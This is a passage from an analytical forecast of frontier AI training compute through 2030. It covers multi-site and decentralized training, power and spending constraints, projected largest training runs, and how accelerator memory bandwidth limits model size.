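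Startups have gone somewhat further. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the largest low-communication pretraining runs at 6e22 to 6e23 FLOP. In one of them, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using DiLoCo with H = 100. Contributors alternated between about 38 minutes of training and seven minutes of synchronizing, so communication took 16% of the run. Another company, Covenant AI, was training a 72-billion-parameter model with a related method in December 2025.

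The two main estimates of the quality loss differ. Drawing on the experiments in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a factor of 1.5 in training compute. If the loss grows at a constant rate with each doubling of the number of sites, it is

compute penalty ≈ M^0.195

That gives 1.14 for two sites, 1.3 for four and 1.8 for 23. For eight sites, the penalty equals three months of trend growth.

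In Google's later benchmark results, training with eight groups barely changed the model's scores. The 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8% on text tests, compared with 70.1% under conventional training, and 58.8% on image tests, compared with 58.7%.

These scores are still consistent with a modest penalty. In the same paper, training a conventional 2-billion-parameter model on ten times as much text raised its average text score by 6.7 points. At that rate, a 1.5-fold loss of compute would lower the score by only about 1.2 points, and otherwise similar runs differed by up to half a point. The eight-group version of this model scored 0.7 points lower than the conventional one with the least text, but 0.4 points higher with 50 times as much. The penalty may therefore shrink in longer runs, which would help frontier training. A compute penalty of 1.0 (no loss) to 1.5 times for eight sites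 covers both sets of results.

Compression has a clearer limit. When Google sent each number in four bits instead of 16, the model's error rose by 0.09%, but at two bits it rose by 32%. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* points out that DiLoCo's merges can still be a bottleneck on slow links. The links between a large company's data centers, though, are much faster than ordinary internet connections.

### Reinforcement learning needs less bandwidth

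The figures above are for pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many answers, a program scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Developers can generate the answers at distant sites because the copies of the model that write them can be slightly out of date, often by two to five updates, according to Epoch AI.

The traffic is also mostly one-way. The training site sends out new parameters and receives text, which is much smaller. A billion tokens at four bytes each take up 4 GB, 1/20,000 the size of the 80 TB model. Sending that model to another site would take about 11 minutes at 1 Tb/s, and the other site could keep generating text with the old version during the transfer.

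Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Generating answers used four times as much compute as updating the model. At that ratio, a 1 GW training site could use answers from 4 GW of data centers elsewhere. The ratio at frontier companies may differ, but a large share of their reinforcement learning does not need to run near the chips that update the model.

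Lockwood (2026) goes further in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*. He worked on a giant training cluster at Microsoft and argues that reasoning models have since made such clusters much less important. He takes data from about two dozen production runs to suggest that developers now prefer to train moderately sized models for hours or days. The sample is small and may not include the leading developers. OpenAI still used more than 100,000 GPUs at one site for GPT-6 Astra.

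### Runs that have happened and systems that could support them

Google has already trained frontier models across more than one data center. It used synchronous data parallelism for Gemini Ultra, although Transformer notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unknown. The other confirmed runs in the table either linked nearby buildings or were well below frontier scale.

| Project | Distance | What is known |
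|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | Unknown | Frontier model trained across several data centers |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 | Nearby buildings | Frontier model trained with data parallelism between buildings |
| Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter model | 1,000 km | Test between two data centers in 2025 |
| Google's 12-billion-parameter model | Four US regions | Research run with Decoupled DiLoCo |
| Microsoft's Fairwater | About 1,100 km | Two linked sites, with no publicly identified run across both |

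Fairwater is the clearest example of a system built for synchronous training over long distances. The Atlanta site opened in October 2025. By June 2026 the Wisconsin site was running and linked to Atlanta, according to ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине*. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says that each site can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs and that a dedicated optical network joins the sites.

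Microsoft describes a network of sites working on one training job and says this could shorten some jobs from months to weeks, but it has not named a model it trained this way. The network can also move separate jobs to whichever site has free GPUs, so its existence alone is not evidence that Microsoft has pretrained a model across sites.

Google has not announced a frontier model trained with DiLoCo. *Google Explores Distributed AI Training* (Miller, July 2026) still described the work as research.

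### The site limit in a forecast

A forecaster can treat linked sites as one larger site and then subtract the cost of splitting the run:

gain = total compute ÷ compute at the largest site ÷ cost of splitting

Adding a second site of equal size doubles the available compute, equivalent to 5.2 months of trend growth. The gain falls to 4.8 months if synchronization makes the run 5% longer, and to 4.2 months with DiLoCo and a penalty factor of 1.14. With eight equal sites, the gain is about 15 months for synchronous training and at least 12 for DiLoCo. With either method, the overhead of splitting the run is much smaller than the gain from the added sites.

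These gains apply only when power at the largest site is what limits training. Linking sites does not produce more accelerators, and the developer has to reserve all the sites at once. That is harder for companies such as OpenAI, which rent from several cloud providers, than for Google, which owns its network. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, has suggested that the sites would need to be relatively close together, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft Azure CTO claims distribution of AI training is needed*.

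Epoch AI expects companies to build the largest campuses they can before they split a training run across sites. One planned site in Wyoming could eventually reach 10 GW, which would postpone the need to split.

Through 2027, the largest campus and any data centers close to it are still the best guide to the largest pretraining run, since no developer has confirmed a frontier run across distant sites. For 2030, the combined power of a developer's linked sites is a better guide. It seems about 80% likely that by then a developer with several gigawatt-scale sites could use at least two of them for one pretraining run and lose no more than 15% of their combined compute. If that proves impossible, a developer with two 4 GW campuses would have to train on one of them, which would set it back about five months of trend growth.

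## Projecting the largest training run to 2030

Epoch AI's highest estimate for a known training run is still 5e26 FLOP, for Grok 4, from July 2025. The developers of the leading 2026 models have published too little for a comparable figure, so projecting to 2030 first requires estimating the size of their training runs. Power is a good starting point, because developers often give the size of their data centers in gigawatts.

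### How much training a gigawatt allows

The computing equipment for one Blackwell GPU draws about 2,175 watts, and Epoch AI allows about 20% more for cooling and other overhead in AI data centers. One gigawatt can therefore run about 380,000 packages, or close to 800,000 dies. With 8-bit numbers, each die performs 2.5e15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilization for three months (7.9 million seconds), the run comes to

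800,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 ≈ 6e27 FLOP

It would be half as large with 16-bit numbers. A run of 1e28 FLOP would need 1.6 GW for three months, or 1 GW for nearly five months. Rubin GPUs do more work per watt, so a gigawatt of them could perform about 1.7e28 FLOP in three months at the speed assumed for the two linked Rubin sites.

The same method gives a rough size for the runs of 2026, again with 8-bit arithmetic. If GPT-6 Astra was trained on 100,000 Blackwell GPUs for three months, the run took 1.6e27 FLOP. Dean's share for pretraining is a fifth, and a fifth of the H100e that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have performed 2.2e27 FLOP. A reasonable estimate for the largest run finished by the end of 2026 is therefore 2e27 FLOP, though it could easily be half or twice that. This estimate implies that the largest run has grown only 2.6-fold a year since Grok 4. Even if the run were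 twice that size, growth would be about fourfold a year, below the fivefold trend.

The hardware for a larger run already exists. Epoch AI puts SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, the largest known site, at 1.5 million H100e, enough to finish a run of 9.5e27 FLOP in three months. But SpaceXAI rents part of the site to Anthropic, and both companies need chips to serve customers, so the site's full capacity is only an upper limit on what a training run could use.

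### Projections that extend the trend

In its 2024 study of the limits to scaling, Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year, which would bring the largest run to 2e29 FLOP in 2030. Its power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 H100s needed 27 MW. A run of 2e29 FLOP would use about 5,000 times as much compute. Epoch AI expected chips to do four times as much work per watt by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long. Together these would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, leaving the run needing about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 GW.

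Epoch AI also estimated the largest run that each possible constraint would allow in 2030:

| Constraint | Supply available for one run | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW | 1e28–3e29 FLOP |
| Power across several US sites | 2–45 GW | 2e28–2e30 |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100e | 1e29–5e30 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28–2e32 |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3e30–1e32 |

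"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" concluded that a 2e29 FLOP training run would probably be feasible by 2030 and that power would be the first constraint. Its power estimate depends heavily on the assumed run length. If runs still last 72 days in 2030, as Llama's did, a run of that size will need about 17 GW.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that training compute will keep growing four- to fivefold a year and that the largest models will use about 1e29 FLOP by 2030. The clusters would cost about $200 billion and need about 10 GW. The main things that could slow this growth are a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or power, while AI systems that automate much of AI research could speed it up. The report also puts the 2030 models at 1,000 times the compute of today's largest. That would be 5e29 FLOP if measured from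 Grok 4, so it matches the 1e29 figure only if "today's largest" means models trained with about 1e26 FLOP.

On the forecast's own numbers, the upper end of that growth range cannot last until 2030. According to the forecast, a frontier run uses about 2.5% of the world's installed AI compute while it is running, and installed compute grows 2.3-fold a year. After five years, a single run would need 40% of all installed compute if its compute grew fourfold a year, and more than 100% if it grew fivefold.

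Extending the trend of fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 leads to a similar problem. It gives 1.6e30 FLOP in mid-2030, eight times the 2e29 FLOP that Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found feasible by 2030. Training compute would need to grow only 3.3-fold a year to reach 2e29 FLOP by mid-2030.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) multiplies three trends: spending on the largest cluster, the price-performance of chips, and the length of runs. In its median case, spending grows about threefold a year to $200 billion in 2030, and the first model above 1e28 FLOP appears in 2028. In its conservative case, spending levels off at $30 billion and the first such model appears in 2029. In its aggressive case, a single cluster costs $1 trillion in 2030 and the first such model appears in 2027.

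Epoch AI first set the 2030 figures at $300 billion for the median case and $2 trillion for the aggressive one, but lowered both because the total power needed for training looked unreasonably high. Even after this cut, training in the aggressive case would need 700 GW in 2030, about seven times what Epoch AI expected all AI data centers to have by then. The aggressive case may still be useful for 2027, but its projections for later years are hard to believe.

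### How long a run can usefully last

Epoch AI finds that frontier training runs have lengthened by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. It expects them to reach the longest useful length, about nine months, around May 2027, with a 90% confidence interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

The limit exists because a run that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Suppose both together improve at a rate g, and the run has to finish on a fixed date. A run of length T then achieves an effective amount of compute proportional to

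T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the combined growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and chip performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much performance per dollar. That makes g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.4 per year, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length would be less than six months.

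Training runs may already have stopped getting longer. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs have settled at around two months. Without longer runs, fivefold growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold unless developers added chips faster.

In principle, developers could use the remaining time to train for longer. Extending a run from three months to nine would triple its compute without any new chips, which equals eight months of growth at the trend rate. But the model would also come out six months later, so the developer would end up only about two months ahead of the trend.

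### Lead times

Epoch AI argues in another analysis that investors will not pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They are more likely to pay for a step of perhaps tenfold, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. Each step takes longer because the projects get bigger:

| What the developer needs | Spending on compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rented GPUs | Under $30 million | Almost none |
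| Its own GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade to a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

OpenAI was using more than $15 billion worth of compute, and the total was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. But each tenfold increase in scale is estimated to add about a year to lead times, which would move the date to around 2035.

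The five-year delay depends heavily on how the extra time is added up. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only 1.8 tenfold steps, so adding one year per step would give about 2032. Epoch AI gets 2035 because it assumes the delays accumulate as the cluster grows. At one point it also refers to an increase of eight months per step, and it says four months is plausible.

Little sign of this slowdown has appeared since then. According to Epoch AI's November 2026 figures, gigawatt-scale data centers take about 2.1 years to build, near the short end of the range in the table. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's estimate. The argument for a slowdown is stronger for chip factories, since most of TSMC's extra 3-nanometer capacity will not open until 2028.

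Lead times also limit a developer's total compute more directly than they limit its largest run. Epoch AI notes that developers could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by using a larger share of their chips for training.

### When spending stops growing

*Slowdown After 2028* projects what would happen if spending on the largest cluster leveled off. A cluster of 100,000 H100s cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and the essay puts the cost of OpenAI's Abilene site at $22–28 billion, which implies 2.35-fold growth per year. At that rate, the largest cluster would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. According to the essay, the 2028 figure is just about plausible, but the 2030 figure is very unlikely unless AI has become far more capable by then.

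Once spending stops rising, the compute of the largest cluster can grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4-fold a year. Doubling it would then take 25 months instead of about five. According to the essay, repeating the 2,000-fold growth of 2022–2028 would take another 22 years.

Most of this slowdown would come after 2030. The $140 billion cluster could train a model with about 5e28 FLOP in 2028, using 16-bit numbers. Growth of 1.4-fold a year would then bring the largest run to 1e29 FLOP in 2030, the same figure as in *AI in 2030*, even though the two forecasts have very different outlooks.

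Some commenters on the essay think it exaggerates the slowdown because it assumes that chip makers keep their present profit margins. One wrote that data centers with Nvidia GPUs would cost 30–60% less if Nvidia lost most of its margin. Another used chip supply to estimate that compute would grow 1.56-fold a year in the long run, with chip production growing 1.3-fold and hardware performance 1.2-fold.

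The essay's author replied that lower margins would bring only a one-time gain. Even if 90% of the price of an H100 server were profit, removing that profit would save about $31,000 of the $49,000 that each chip costs with its share of the data center. The same budget would then buy about 2.6 times as much compute, which would shorten the 22-year wait by less than three years.

For 2030, though, a one-time gain of 2.6-fold would be large, equal to seven months of trend growth. It would require almost all of Nvidia's margin to disappear within a few years, which is unlikely while chips are scarce. It would also help Google less, because Google already avoids much of that margin by using its own TPUs. The choice between 1.4-fold and 1.56-fold annual growth matters less by 2030, because over two years it changes the largest run by a factor of only 1.24.

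### Spending and compute plans in 2026

Spending was still growing rapidly in late 2026. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta had more than $210 billion of capital spending in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* found that capital spending by these companies and Oracle grew 70% a year. If that continued, the five would spend $770 billion in 2026. Fitzgerald's total leaves out Oracle, so spending seems close to the trend. There are small signs of strain. The companies' full-year forecasts imply that spending will be about the same in the fourth quarter as in the third, and Microsoft lowered its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data-center capacity.

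Paying for further growth will be harder. According to Epoch AI, the five companies' free cash flow, the money left over after capital spending, will fall to zero or below if spending stays on trend. Alphabet's has already been negative for two quarters in a row, most recently at −$9.1 billion, and the company raised $28.7 billion from debt and $12.4 billion from selling shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet's stock then fell by a record amount, cutting its market value by nearly $500 billion.

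But some of this spending is already producing revenue. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and the division's operating income more than tripled.

Bank of America estimates that capital spending could reach $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). That is about 1.6 times the 2026 total, although the two figures may cover different companies. Chip performance per dollar has recently grown by a factor of 1.49 each year. If that continued and the companies spent the same share on chips, they could buy about 2.4 times as much new compute in 2027 as in 2026. Under the same estimate, the companies would spend about $163 billion more than they take in, so this spending depends on lenders and shareholders remaining willing to fund it.

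OpenAI is on course for about 7 million H100e at the end of 2026, and Dean projects 18 million a year later. If OpenAI used a fifth of its chips for one three-month run, it could train a model with about 9e27 FLOP in 2027 and 2.3e28 in 2028. Using a third would raise the 2028 figure to 3.8e28.

Fourfold annual growth in the leading developers' compute would be much harder to sustain once their share of the world's chips stops rising. World spending on AI infrastructure would then have to more than double every year, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis. If spending were $1 trillion in 2027 and chips kept improving at their recent rate, it would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, the latter being roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

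### Three cases for 2027 to 2030

The table gives the largest run finished by the end of each year. The number in parentheses is that year's growth.

| | Slow | Middle | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happens to spending | Stops growing after 2027 | Grows more slowly each year | Follows the trend through 2028, then slows |
| 2026, estimated | 2e27 FLOP | 2e27 | 2e27 |
| 2027 | 5e27 (2.5×) | 8e27 (4×) | 1e28 (5×) |
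| 2028 | 7.5e27 (1.5×) | 2.4e28 (3×) | 5e28 (5×) |
| 2029 | 1.1e28 (1.5×) | 6e28 (2.5×) | 2e29 (4×) |
| 2030 | 1.7e28 (1.5×) | 1.2e29 (2×) | 6e29 (3×) |
| Reaches 1e28 FLOP | Autumn 2029 | Early 2028 | End of 2027 |

The middle case follows OpenAI's plans through 2028 and then slows as the leading developers run out of spare chips to take from others. The slow case assumes that developers finish the sites already under construction but do not spend more on the next ones, so the largest run grows only with the price-performance of chips. It also assumes that they keep using most of their biggest sites for other work, since a training run on Colossus 2 alone could already come close to 1e28 FLOP. In the fast case, investors keep funding developers despite negative cash flow, and developers either train for longer or link several sites.

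The largest training run finished by the end of 2030 has a roughly 80% chance of using between 1.7e28 and 6e29 FLOP. This estimate is a judgment based on the spending figures and on how much the published projections disagree.

All three cases pass 1e28 FLOP, the scale at which utilization would start to fall on H100 servers, according to the 2024 estimate. The date they pass it matters less than it would have in 2024, because a cluster of NVL72 racks can probably stay efficient up to about 7e29 FLOP. The middle case stays well below that limit through 2030, and the fast case ends just under it.

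Power is a greater obstacle in the fast case. With Rubin GPUs, a run of 6e29 FLOP would need nearly 12 GW for nine months, though later chips should need less. The middle case's run of 1.2e29 FLOP would need about 7 GW for three months or 2.3 GW for nine.

The largest training run in 2030 uses seven times as much compute in the middle case as in the slow case, a gap equal to about 15 months of trend growth. Larger and faster scale-up domains add at most two and a half months of growth, so the size of the largest run depends far more on investors' willingness to keep paying.

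The dates also depend on the estimate for 2026. If the largest run of 2026 was 4e27 FLOP, the middle case would reach 1e28 FLOP in the summer of 2027 instead of early 2028.

Developers can also hold back a run voluntarily, for example because safety tests reveal a problem. If one developer pauses for two months, a competitor's run may become the largest in the meantime. The projected date slips by the full two months only if every developer capable of such a run pauses. Construction can continue during a pause, so the next run may still start on time and be as large as planned. A pause long enough to make investors cut spending on new sites would have a more lasting effect, moving the projection toward the slow case.

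## How scale-up memory limits the size of models

A developer that trains a very large model also has to run it for users at an acceptable speed. To generate text, the accelerators have to read the model's parameters from HBM repeatedly. If the model fills several scale-up domains, each token also has to pass through them one after another. The memory in a domain may therefore limit how large a model is worth training. The same limit applies during reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate large amounts of text to learn from.

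### From memory speed to model size

An informal forecast from 2026 turns this argument into a calculation. It starts with the time an accelerator needs to read all its HBM once:

read time = memory per stack ÷ bandwidth per stack

In a GB200 rack, the first version of the NVL72, each HBM stack holds 24 GB and delivers about 1 TB/s, so reading a full stack takes about 24 milliseconds. All the stacks in a rack work in parallel, so reading the whole rack takes no longer than reading one stack. A rack serves many users at once, and their tokens together use nearly all of an MoE model's experts.

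The forecast assumes each user should get up to 80 tokens per second. With multi-token prediction, the model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in a single pass. If each pass yields three tokens, it can take 3/80 of a second, or 37.5 milliseconds.

A model too large for one rack can run as a pipeline across several racks. The forecast gives half of each rack's memory to parameters and half to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text each user has already exchanged with the model. With N racks, a token waits for the parameters in every rack, which takes N half-reads. Each rack handles only 1/N of the users at a time, so reading the cache adds just one more half-read over the whole pipeline:

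time per pass = (N + 1) × read time ÷ 2

Two GB200 racks need 36 milliseconds, but three need 48, so the longest pipeline that meets the target is two racks.

Parameters stored in four bits take half a byte each. Half the memory at two parameters per byte comes to one parameter for every byte of total memory:

largest model = number of racks × bytes of memory per rack

Two GB200 racks, with 13.8 TB each, can therefore hold about 27 trillion parameters. The table gives the forecast's results for other systems.

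| System | Read time | Longest pipeline | Memory per system | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 server, 8 GPUs | 20 ms | 2 | 0.64 TB | 1.3 trillion parameters |
| GB200 NVL72 | 24 ms | 2 | 13.8 TB | 27 trillion |
| GB300 NVL72 | 36 ms | 1 | 20.7 TB | 21 trillion |
| Rubin NVL72 | 13 ms | 4 | 20.7 TB | 83 trillion |
| Kyber with the original Rubin Ultra | 13 ms | 4 | 110.6 TB | 442 trillion |

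The GB300 has more memory than the GB200 but a lower limit, because its bandwidth is the same and each stack takes longer to read. Rearranging the formulas shows why. If fractions of a rack were possible, the limit would be

largest model = 75 milliseconds × memory bandwidth per rack − memory per rack

with bandwidth in bytes per second and memory in bytes. Bandwidth therefore matters more than capacity. Larger domains raise the limit mainly because they have more stacks to read in parallel.

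Rubin's result has become less secure since the forecast appeared. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026), Nvidia in September lowered the listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s per GPU. This raises the read time to 15 milliseconds, so four racks take exactly 37.5 milliseconds. Any further cut would reduce the pipeline to three racks and the limit on model size to 62 trillion parameters.

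Nvidia also lowered Rubin's NVLink speed from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, counting both directions, reportedly because it could not keep the signal clean enough at the higher rate (Hardwareluxx, *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect*). The memory calculation leaves out the time data spends on NVLink, so real speeds will be lower than the target on any of these systems. AMD's competing Helios rack has 31 TB of memory, with 23.3 TB/s of bandwidth per GPU. By the same method, three Helios racks could serve a model with 93 trillion parameters.

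The limit is also less strict than it appears in the table. At 40 tokens per second instead of 80, a pipeline could use nine Rubin racks and hold 187 trillion parameters. Developers can also spread each layer's experts over several racks, which then read them in parallel. Every layer then needs two exchanges over the scale-out network. At 2–10 microseconds per exchange, the delays in a 100-layer model add up to 0.4–2 milliseconds per pass. That is a small part of 37.5 milliseconds, although congestion and the time to send the data would add to the delay.

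### How large a model the compute can train

A memory limit matters only if developers have enough compute to train a model that reaches it. The forecast estimates the best model size for each year from three assumptions:

- A model without experts needs about 40 training tokens per parameter.
- A model with 8 total parameters for each active one needs 120 tokens per active parameter, and a model with 30 needs 240.
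- Developers have 200 trillion different tokens to train on. If they need more, they make up half the shortfall, measured as a ratio, by repeating data and half by making the model larger.

For 2028 the forecast assumes 2e28 FLOP, slightly less than the 2.4e28 of the middle case. With 30 total parameters per active one, the best size with unlimited data is

active parameters = √(2e28 ÷ (6 × 240)) ≈ 3.7 trillion

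That model needs about 900 trillion tokens, 4.5 times the supply. The developer therefore multiplies the active parameters by √4.5, or about 2.1, and goes through the data 2.1 times. The resulting model has 7.9 trillion active parameters and about 240 trillion total parameters.

| Year | Training compute | Best model size | Memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 2e26 FLOP | 4.2 trillion parameters | 1.1–1.3 trillion |
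| 2025 | 6e26 | 7.2 trillion | 27 trillion |
| 2026 | 1.3e27 | 10 trillion | 21–27 trillion |
| 2027 | 6e27 | 30 trillion | 83 trillion |
| 2028 | 2e28 | 240 trillion | 442 trillion |
| 2029 | 8e28 | 650 trillion | 1,700 trillion |
| 2030 | 1e29 | 790 trillion | 2,900 trillion |

Memory clearly limited models in 2024, when the best size was more than three times what servers could handle at the target speed. In 2027 it still limits the ratio of total to active parameters. A model with a ratio of 30 would need 96 trillion parameters, too many for four Rubin racks to hold, so the forecast assumes a ratio of 8. From 2028, models with a ratio of 30 fit in memory, and pretraining compute becomes the limit instead. The figures for 2029 and 2030 depend on Feynman systems that join eight Kyber racks, and these systems may arrive later than the forecast assumes.

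Most of the jump from 30 trillion to 240 trillion parameters comes from the higher ratio. At a ratio of 8, the best model for 2028 would have about 75 trillion parameters. The forecast relies on small-scale experiments in which a ratio of 8 was worth 3 times the compute of a model without experts, and a ratio of 30 was worth 6 times. Going from 8 to 30 is therefore worth at most twice the compute, or 5.2 months of trend growth. The gain is probably smaller for a model that has to repeat its data, because higher ratios need more training tokens.

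### Rubin Ultra with less memory

The 442 trillion figure assumes that Kyber racks are widely installed in 2028 and that each holds 144 Rubin Ultra packages, each with four compute dies and 768 GB of memory. Nvidia showed such a package with 1 TB, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray*. The larger memory stacks would take longer to read, which would shorten the pipeline to three racks and leave the limit at 442 trillion.

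Two later reports describe changes that would each halve the memory of a rack. If Kyber has slipped to 2028, most of the Rubin Ultra chips installed by then will be in Oberon racks, which hold 72 packages instead of 144. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design* describes a package with two compute dies, which would probably have half as many memory stacks.

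With only one of these changes, a rack would have 55 TB, and four racks could serve a model with about 220 trillion parameters, close to the 240 trillion that the forecast's compute can train. A developer could serve the larger model on five racks and still get 77 tokens per second, so the slip would have very little effect.

With both changes, a rack has only about 28 TB, and the memory shortage may reduce that further. Since the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia has been considering several cheaper memory options for Rubin Ultra without settling on one, according to TrendForce research in 聯合新聞網's *集邦：2027年DRAM供給持續緊張 輝達評估下調Rubin Ultra HBM配置*. Nvidia could use the older HBM4 instead of HBM4E, or stack eight memory dies instead of twelve. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* lists versions under test with 192 GB and 256 GB, which eight stacks of eight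 dies would hold with HBM4 and HBM4E respectively. In September, *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026) reported a move toward eight-die stacks.

The next table applies the forecast's method to an Oberon rack for each option, assuming eight stacks per package and the lower end of TrendForce's range for memory speed.

| Memory in a two-die Rubin Ultra | Per package | Per rack | Read time | Longest pipeline | Largest model |
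|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM4E, 12 dies per stack | 384 GB | 27.6 TB | 13.4 ms | 4 racks | 111 trillion parameters |
| HBM4E, 8 dies per stack | 256 GB | 18.4 TB | 8.9 ms | 7 racks | 129 trillion |
| HBM4, 12 dies per stack | 288 GB | 20.7 TB | 12.8 ms | 4 racks | 83 trillion |
| HBM4, 8 dies per stack | 192 GB | 13.8 TB | 8.5 ms | 7 racks | 97 trillion |

The limits are 104–147 trillion at the top of TrendForce's range. Every option falls well short of 240 trillion, so under the forecast's assumptions, memory would again limit the size of models in 2028.

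The shorter stacks do little harm by themselves, because the accelerator can read them faster and the pipeline can use more racks. Most of the loss comes from having fewer stacks in each rack. This fits TrendForce's account, in which Nvidia puts faster memory first and more GPUs second. Using stacks of eight instead of twelve lets the same supply of HBM equip 1.5 times as many GPUs. If HBM were the only limit on production, the extra GPUs would equal three months of trend growth. But logic wafers are also scarce, so the real gain would be smaller.

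A developer with two-die Oberon racks could still serve the 240-trillion-parameter model, but at roughly 35–50 tokens per second. Or it could keep the 7.9 trillion active parameters and use fewer experts, for a total of 83–147 trillion parameters. The ratio of total to active parameters would then be 10 to 19 instead of 30. Based on interpolation between the experiments' results for ratios of 8 and 30, this would be equivalent to dividing compute by 1.3 to 1.7, or losing two to four months of trend growth.

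The loss is probably smaller, perhaps one or two months, because repeated data reduces the benefit of a high ratio and many users would accept slower answers. It should also be temporary. Two-die packages in Kyber racks would bring the limit back to about 220 trillion if Nvidia keeps 12-die stacks of HBM4E.

The result also depends on how much compute developers have in 2028. In the slow case, they have 7.5e27 FLOP and the best model size is about 110 trillion parameters, which some of the reduced racks could serve at full speed. In the fast case, they have 5e28 FLOP and the best size is about 470 trillion parameters, slightly more than even the original Kyber design allows.

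### GPT-4.5, TPU pods and the models of 2026

GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, looks like a model that was too large for its hardware. OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. The forecast's guess is that OpenAI trained it with about 6e26 FLOP, which would suit a model with 7.2 trillion parameters. On H100 servers, such a model would need a pipeline of 12 servers and could generate at most 23 tokens per second. Five servers with eight B200s each could raise that maximum to 44.

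The price gives another rough estimate. Lockwood does not name GPT-4.5, but he describes a "massive" OpenAI model released that month that cost 15 times as much per token as GPT-4o. Assuming that OpenAI earned similar margins on both models and that GPT-4o fitted on one eight-GPU server, he infers that the larger model needed 15 servers, or 120 GPUs. But the price per token reflects how much GPU time each token takes, which doesn't determine the number of servers, because 15 servers together can handle many more users than one. His estimate is close to the 12 servers above, but both figures are too uncertain for one to confirm the other.

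OpenAI announced in April that it would retire the model and shut it down in July, according to Lockwood. High serving costs are a plausible reason. But NVL72 racks were arriving in volume in the first half of 2025, and two of them could have held a model nearly four times as large. If memory had been the main problem, OpenAI could have brought the model back once it had enough racks. It didn't, which suggests that the model was also not good enough to justify its cost, at least compared with the reasoning models OpenAI was developing at the same time.

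Google provides a different test because its scale-up domains have been large for years. A TPU v4 pod has 4,096 chips with 32 GB each, or 131 TB. A Kyber rack with the 1 TB packages that Nvidia showed would have had only slightly more, about 147 TB. By the forecast's method, one pod could serve a model with 131 trillion parameters. The best model size for the compute available in 2024 was about 4 trillion parameters, so memory did not limit the size of Google's models. OpenAI still stayed competitive with much smaller domains, which suggests that developers can work around the disadvantage of exceeding the memory limit.

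A pod's total memory also overstates the size of MoE model it can serve well, because expert traffic has to stay within a small part of the torus. A pod of Google's newer TPU v7 has up to 9,216 chips with 192 GB each. An 8×8×8 block of 512 chips has 98 TB, close to the 111 TB assumed for a Kyber rack in the forecast. But if every chip in the block sends data to every other, the block can use only about a sixth of its link capacity. TPUs may still have an advantage for models with tens of trillions of parameters until Nvidia's larger racks arrive, but this is hard to check because Google has not published the sizes of its Gemini models.

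Companies have mostly disclosed prices and hardware for the largest models of 2026. Anthropic charges $10 per million input tokens for Mythos 5, twice the price of its earlier Opus 4.6. The size of the cluster OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra is also known, but neither company has published a parameter count for its model.

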